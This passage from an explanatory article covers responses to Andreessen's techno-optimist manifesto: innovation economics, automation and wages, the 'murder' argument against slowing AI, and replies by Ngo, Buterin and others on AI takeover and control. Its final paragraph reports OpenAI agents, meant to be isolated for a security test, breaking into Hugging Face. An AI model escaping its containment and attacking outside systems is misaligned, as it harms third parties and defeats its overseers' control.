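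Karpf responded to Smith's essay by arguing that Smith was a pragmatist without realizing it. He agreed with both of Smith's active positions and said a pessimist could hold them too, in a gloomier tone. Karpf read Andreessen as believing instead that the techno-capital machine will improve everyone's life as long as regulators, journalists and safety staff keep out of the way. His example was Cruise, a self-driving car company that California had just ordered off its roads. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian and driven on for another 20 feet, and Karpf said the company had then lied to regulators about it. He guessed that Andreessen would blame the regulators more than the company, while Smith would want a penalty large enough to deter others.

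Karpf is speculating about what Andreessen would have said about Cruise, but the manifesto mostly supports his reading. Andreessen is an active optimist about the pace of technology, since he wants people to advance it deliberately and fears that they will let it stall. He is close to a passive optimist about its benefits, writing that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology, that falling prices benefit everyone, and that more technology can solve any material problem. The main exception is his support for a welfare system, which voters have to choose.

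Smith's version therefore replaces the manifesto more than it defends it. He keeps its enthusiasm for growth and hostility to de-growth, but gives public institutions the role Andreessen gives markets, and argues that the benefits depend on policies Andreessen tends to treat as obstacles. Someone persuaded by Smith could support a research agency, a safety regulator and a carbon tax and still share all of his optimism.

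### Do innovators keep only 2% of the value they create?

Andreessen cites William Nordhaus, another of his patron saints, for the claim that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and society gets the other 98%. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The exact ratio is 49 to 1, which he rounds up. Nordhaus's estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) was 2.2%, or about 44 to 1. The rounding doesn't affect the argument.

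Nordhaus studied US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can cut its price by less than the saving and keep the difference. Nordhaus called this difference "Schumpeterian profit", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and estimated it by comparing profits with productivity growth across the economy rather than tracing individual inventions. He concluded that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving, and that competition removes around a fifth of this advantage each year. On an invention that saves $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $4.50 in the third, while the saving itself continued. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

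Nordhaus's estimate of how the savings from innovation are divided is good evidence against the idea that inventors profit mainly at everyone else's expense. It doesn't show that any particular technology is harmless, because it doesn't cover damage that a product's price leaves out. The makers of leaded petrol may well have kept only a small part of its value to drivers, but children still breathed the lead. Climate change, the subject of the work that won Nordhaus a Nobel prize, is another example of such damage.

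An average over half a century of American business also hides the exceptions, and his data stop before Google and Facebook became giants. In a passage that *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) quotes, the commentator Matt Yglesias calls the mistake of reasoning from the average to each case the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". He says that technology has done enormous good on balance, and that people wrongly infer from this that every new technology is good.

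Smith concludes from the same economics that the more philanthropic innovation is, the stronger the case for government help, which is awkward for Andreessen. If innovators keep so little of what they create, they have too little reason to innovate, and a free market will produce less new technology than people would benefit from. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality, and it is a standard argument for public research funding, tax credits and patents.

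### Does technology raise wages?

Andreessen argues that markets set pay by a worker's marginal productivity, and that technology, "which raises productivity", must therefore raise wages. The second step omits the word "marginal". Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which an employer considers when deciding whether to hire and how much to offer, while average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers.

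Suppose ten people in a warehouse pack 1,000 parcels a day, an average of 100 each, and an eleventh would add 80. If each parcel earns the company $2, it would pay up to $160 a day for that extra person. The company then installs machines that do nearly all the packing. Four people now look after them and the warehouse ships 1,200 parcels a day, so productivity, measured as average output per worker, has tripled to 300 parcels. But a fifth worker would add only 20 parcels, so the most the company would pay for another worker has fallen by three quarters, to $40. If it had instead bought better scanners that let an eleventh packer add 120 parcels, it would have paid up to $240 for that worker.

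Andreessen's claim holds for the scanners but not for the machines. He treats AI as something like the scanners, since he says "Augmented Intelligence" raises marginal productivity, but he gives no reason to expect that companies will use AI mainly to help workers rather than replace them. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that the work left for people will pay well.

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call the belief that higher productivity automatically lifts wages the "productivity bandwagon". They agree that automation can be good for workers when it saves a great deal or comes with new kinds of work. Early car factories used machines heavily but also needed designers, technicians and clerks, and created demand for steel and oil. Self-checkout tills, by contrast, mostly move the scanning from a cashier to the customer and save little. Acemoglu and Johnson think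 new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from about 1870 to 1970 but have since fallen behind, which has hurt Americans without a four-year degree most. They expect AI on its present course to raise growth modestly and widen inequality. Among other remedies, they propose taxing hiring and equipment at the same rate, so that the tax system stops favouring machines over people.

Andreessen says 300 years of history prove him right, and wages did rise enormously over that time. He also points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. But a long-run rise can include bad periods that last most of a working life. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* describes how Acemoglu and Johnson use the Industrial Revolution as an example of progress that began badly, with children pushing coal carts.

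## Was it an attack on the AI safety field?

The manifesto was partly an attack on the AI safety field. Andreessen condemns slowing AI down, which some people in AI safety were asking for in 2023, but he never names the field and ignores most of its work.

Andreessen's list of names for the "demoralization campaign" begins with "existential risk", ahead of sustainability and ESG. In the section on intelligence, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Seven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Anyone who had signed the letter could fairly conclude that Andreessen was accusing them of something close to murder. 404 Media noticed that he also shared vocabulary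 with e/acc, whose members call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

On the other hand, Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, though an accusation of murder normally applies to people. He also doesn't mention the field's research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or getting them to do what people intend. Much of that research doesn't slow AI development, and some of it makes AI easier to sell.

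Journalists differed over what Andreessen had called murder. He wrote "deceleration", but 404 Media's headline used "AI Regulation". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* stayed closer to his wording with "slowing down AI development". Regulating AI is different from slowing it down. A rule that laboratories must report accidents might not slow development, while a company that holds back a model for more testing slows it without any regulation. Taken literally, Andreessen's sentence covers the company's delay but may not cover the reporting rule.

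Fortune compared the manifesto's hostility to "trust and safety" with the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that laboratory testing can't establish whether AI is safe unless the public also uses it. Trust-and-safety staff don't do that kind of testing, so Andreessen and Altman were talking about different things.

### The "murder" argument

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will prevent deaths that would otherwise happen.
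2. If AI develops more slowly, some of those people will die before it can help them.
3. Stopping a life-saving technology from existing is a form of murder.
4. Therefore slowing AI is a form of murder.

The first two steps are reasonable as long as "AI" means the kind that saves lives. A pause in training the largest general-purpose models might not affect a program that reads X-rays, or the pause might deprive the program's makers of a better model to build on. Delay can kill. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, cites a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials. Ngo blames six of those years on World Health Organization precautions that continued after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

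The third step fails because murder involves an intention to kill, and people who want AI to slow down don't want patients to die. Without that condition, the word is far too broad. It would cover even an investor who backs a photo-sharing app with money that could have paid for vaccine research, a result that a venture capitalist can't want.

Andreessen's argument is better without the word "murder". Delaying AI can cost lives, and anyone who proposes a delay should count them, but the deaths that AI might cause have to count too. Meyer raised this in Fortune (2023) when he asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end".

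Some simple arithmetic shows how the two sides compare. Suppose AI would save *L* lives a year, and slowing it down puts this off for *d* years. The delay then costs *d × L* lives. Suppose the delay also lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and call the reduction Δp. If *N* people are alive, the delay saves Δp × *N* lives in expectation, which means on average across the possible outcomes. The costs and benefits are equal when:

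Δp = (*d × L*) / *N*

With a world population of 8 billion, the break-even reductions are:

| Lives AI would save each year | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | 0.125% |
| 60 million, roughly all deaths | 0.75% (about 1 in 133) | 7.5% |

If AI would save a million people a year, delaying it by a year saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, as long as the delay cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 in 8,000). Even if AI would prevent every death on Earth, a cut of more than 0.75 percentage points would justify the delay.

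This is only an illustration, and it counts only people now alive. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, because after extinction they would never live. But AI might help prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and then delay would do more harm than the table shows.

The dispute therefore depends on Δp, which Andreessen never discusses in the manifesto. He came closer in the June essay, where he argued that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. If that were right and the risk were zero, delay couldn't reduce it, so the deaths delay caused would bring no gain in safety. The murder charge needs a premise like this, but the October manifesto doesn't include one.

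Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, interviewed Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, in 2024. Wiblin said that someone who puts the risk from rogue AI at 0.1% or less would want to go full speed ahead, while someone who puts it at 50% would think that crazy. He found the range between 1% and 10%, where he and Buterin both roughly were, the hardest to act on. Buterin then put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%. At 9%, a one-year delay would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk to save as many lives, on average, as it lost if AI would prevent all deaths, and about one part in 720 if AI would save a million people a year.

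A high total risk doesn't prove that delay would help. Researchers might use an extra year to learn how to control AI systems. But if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones could catch up, and Δp, the reduction in risk from delay, might be negative. People who want a slowdown need to show that it would reduce the risk, a requirement the murder argument omits.

### Replies that made an exception for AI

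Nate Silver makes an exception for AI that might cause extinction but agrees with most of the rest of the manifesto. These positions are consistent, since a person can want nearly every technology sooner and still treat differently the one that might kill everybody. The physicist Mark Buchanan, another techno-optimist, made the broader point that every technology has consequences that people must deal with.

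The economist Robin Hanson also replied, in a post called "Which political axis?", which Buterin counted among the more positive responses. Hanson expects machines very unlike people to replace biological humans eventually, regards them as humanity's descendants, and thinks the alternative is worse. Unlike Silver, he also questions whether this replacement would be a catastrophe. Someone who agrees with him could think human replacement is very likely and still want faster progress.

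Ngo disagrees with that outlook more than with Andreessen's economics. He says that techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history, and that even its best critics underrate how much health and wealth it brought. He describes three "cracks" in it: technology has made wars bigger, allowed exploitation on a larger scale (his present-day example is factory farming), and left the world more exposed to reckless or malicious acts such as the release of an engineered virus. If these were the only problems, he would still be a techno-optimist.

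Ngo changes his mind about techno-optimism because of AI, whose effects he expects in two stages. As a tool, it will make individuals more capable and also widen the cracks, and he says nobody knows which effect will be larger. Later, AI systems will make so many decisions on their own that they will act on their own values. Techno-optimists defend freedom because free people tend to improve the world by human standards, but free AI systems would improve it by their own. Ngo thinks the most likely outcome is a good one, with AI acting as a wise teacher. He objects to hurrying because people could lose control permanently, while a delay would matter little on a cosmic scale. It is much harder to accept that a delay matters little for people who are ill now, and Andreessen's argument is about them.

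Ngo was also troubled by the manifesto's use of ideas from Nick Land, who expects humans to lose control and welcomes that outcome. One reader replied that Andreessen might be borrowing Land's economic ideas without sharing his wish to see humans gone. The manifesto fits the reader's view better, since Andreessen wants the human population to reach 50 billion and says machines should work for people.

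### Buterin's alternative

The most influential reply was Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), published on 27 November. He called his feelings about techno-optimism "warm, but nuanced". OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman ten days earlier and then taken him back. Buterin saw the same argument in that dispute, since much of the discussion was about whether the company was moving too fast.

He agrees with Andreessen on a lot. He says that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful, and supports this with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but they are all small compared with the long rise from better food, sanitation and medicine.

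Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about direction, which he thinks matters as well as speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some reduce the damage that others do. He doesn't believe pursuing profit will by itself produce the right ones. Andreessen treats past successes as evidence that more technology solves the problems technology creates. Buterin agrees that it often does, but says people have to make it happen. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to stop using the chemicals that damaged it.

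Buterin then argues that AI is a special case, for three reasons:

- **Extinction.** He asks which history AI belongs to. It could be the latest in a line of inventions, like the printing press, that frightened people and turned out well. Or it could belong to the much rarer kind of event in which a more capable species displaces a weaker one. ForkLog quotes his phrase for AI, "a new kind of mind".
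- **Life afterwards.** Even if people survive, he doubts that they would want a world in which superintelligent machines make all the important decisions.
- **Tyranny.** AI makes it cheaper to watch and control a population. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify people with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them at home days or months later.

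For the first of these he cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median probability of extinction that researchers gave was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Unlock Blockchain's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of AI Apocalypse* misreported this as 5% to 10% of participants being concerned about extinction, which would be a much less worrying result. The survey measured researchers' opinions, and it did not measure how far a delay would reduce the danger.

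Buterin fears tyranny, so he is wary of the obvious remedy of putting the most powerful AI under one authority. That authority could switch off a dangerous system and would have no rivals to race against, but nobody could escape it if it went bad. Spreading AI among many countries, companies and individuals avoids that problem, but one system may still end up in control if AI's power grows faster than exponentially, because whoever starts slightly ahead would keep increasing their relative lead. The ratios between systems would stay the same only if they all grew exponentially at the same rate.

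He calls his own proposal d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving anyone central control. In biology, that could mean cleaner indoor air, earlier outbreak detection and faster vaccines. It could also mean stronger cryptography in computing and, in public debate, tools like Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. For superintelligence, he suggests brain-computer interfaces, so that people might merge with AI instead of competing with it.

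Defensive technologies might come too late to prevent extinction. Governments had years to respond to the damage to the ozone layer, but they might not have years to respond to an AI that escaped human control. In the interview Buterin accepted a version of this criticism. He said his list of defensive technologies matters a great deal if superintelligence is 50 years away and much less if it is five. He thought the work was worth doing because he gave some probability to each of those timelines, and to 500 years as well. He also said that people who want more time should know what they would use it for.

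AI progress since then has made the shorter timescales harder to dismiss. In 2024, Buterin lowered his estimate of the risk partly because progress over the previous year felt slower to him, but that reason no longer holds.

Vitalik Buterin's essay pleased people who otherwise opposed each other. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever reposted with approval. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), praised it for bringing together ideas that people often think are in tension. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, posted extracts from the essay there the next day. He said much of it resonated with him, but he had mixed feelings about creating movements and ideologies of this kind.

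Wiblin also put to Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it didn't choose a side. The essay does leave the hardest question open, since a government can't use d/acc to decide whether to allow a dangerous training run. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by influencing what people choose to build.

Both men suspected that much of the quarrel over AI risk stemmed from disagreement about how far to trust authority. People who fear concentrated power most will resist any safety plan that needs a central controller, whatever they think of the technical arguments. This fits the manifesto, where Andreessen attacks central planning and speech control at much greater length than existential risk. His repost of Buterin's essay also fits, although a repost is weak evidence of belief. He may object less to the worry about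 AI than to the institutions proposed in response.

### Answers to the June essay

AI safety writers wrote few replies specifically to the manifesto, and Ngo's is the most substantial. Several replies that people associate with it were about Andreessen's June essay. *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for rebuttals of that essay and complained of its "underhanded insults" to the AI safety community. One contributor objected that Andreessen had grouped AI with safe technologies and then inferred that AI was safe, which is also a fair objection to the manifesto.

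In June, four months before the manifesto appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, offered a theory about why Andreessen's arguments seemed so poor to him. He suggested that Andreessen saw public debate as a single dial for progress, which any talk of danger turns down for housing and energy as well as for AI. On that view, the right thing is to cheer for progress and leave out the exceptions. Mowshowitz thought there was some truth in this and wanted the dial turned up almost everywhere himself, but he still wanted an exception for extinction, because people have to be alive to benefit from progress. His theory would also explain the manifesto's lack of qualifications rather well.

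Some accounts say that Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter over a reply to the manifesto. The reply was probably to Andreessen's June 2023 essay instead, because Patel's published rebuttal, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", responds to that essay and came out the same month.

The June essay made claims about AI that AI safety writers could refute. The manifesto contained little for them to answer beyond one phrase in a list and a few lines about murder, which may be why so few of them wrote a full reply.

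### Later evidence

Andreessen's firm has since made it easier to believe that the manifesto was an attack on the AI safety field. a16z put $50 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political fund that can spend without limit on elections but can't give money to candidates. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Targeting him goes well beyond disliking a phrase, since it opposes AI safety legislation in particular. Leading the Future says it wants one national framework in place of many state laws, which someone worried about extinction could also want, but it chose to start with a politician known for a safety law.

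a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises Andreessen's view in April 2026 as that AI utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and contains 8 billion people. This is milder than calling the doomers a cult. It also weakens the murder argument, because if the benefits of AI spread slowly whatever its developers do, a year's delay in development probably causes fewer deaths.

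By late 2026 there was better evidence for both the hopes and the fears about AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study in *Science* in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. But in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. This makes it hard to argue that fears about controlling AI are unwarranted.
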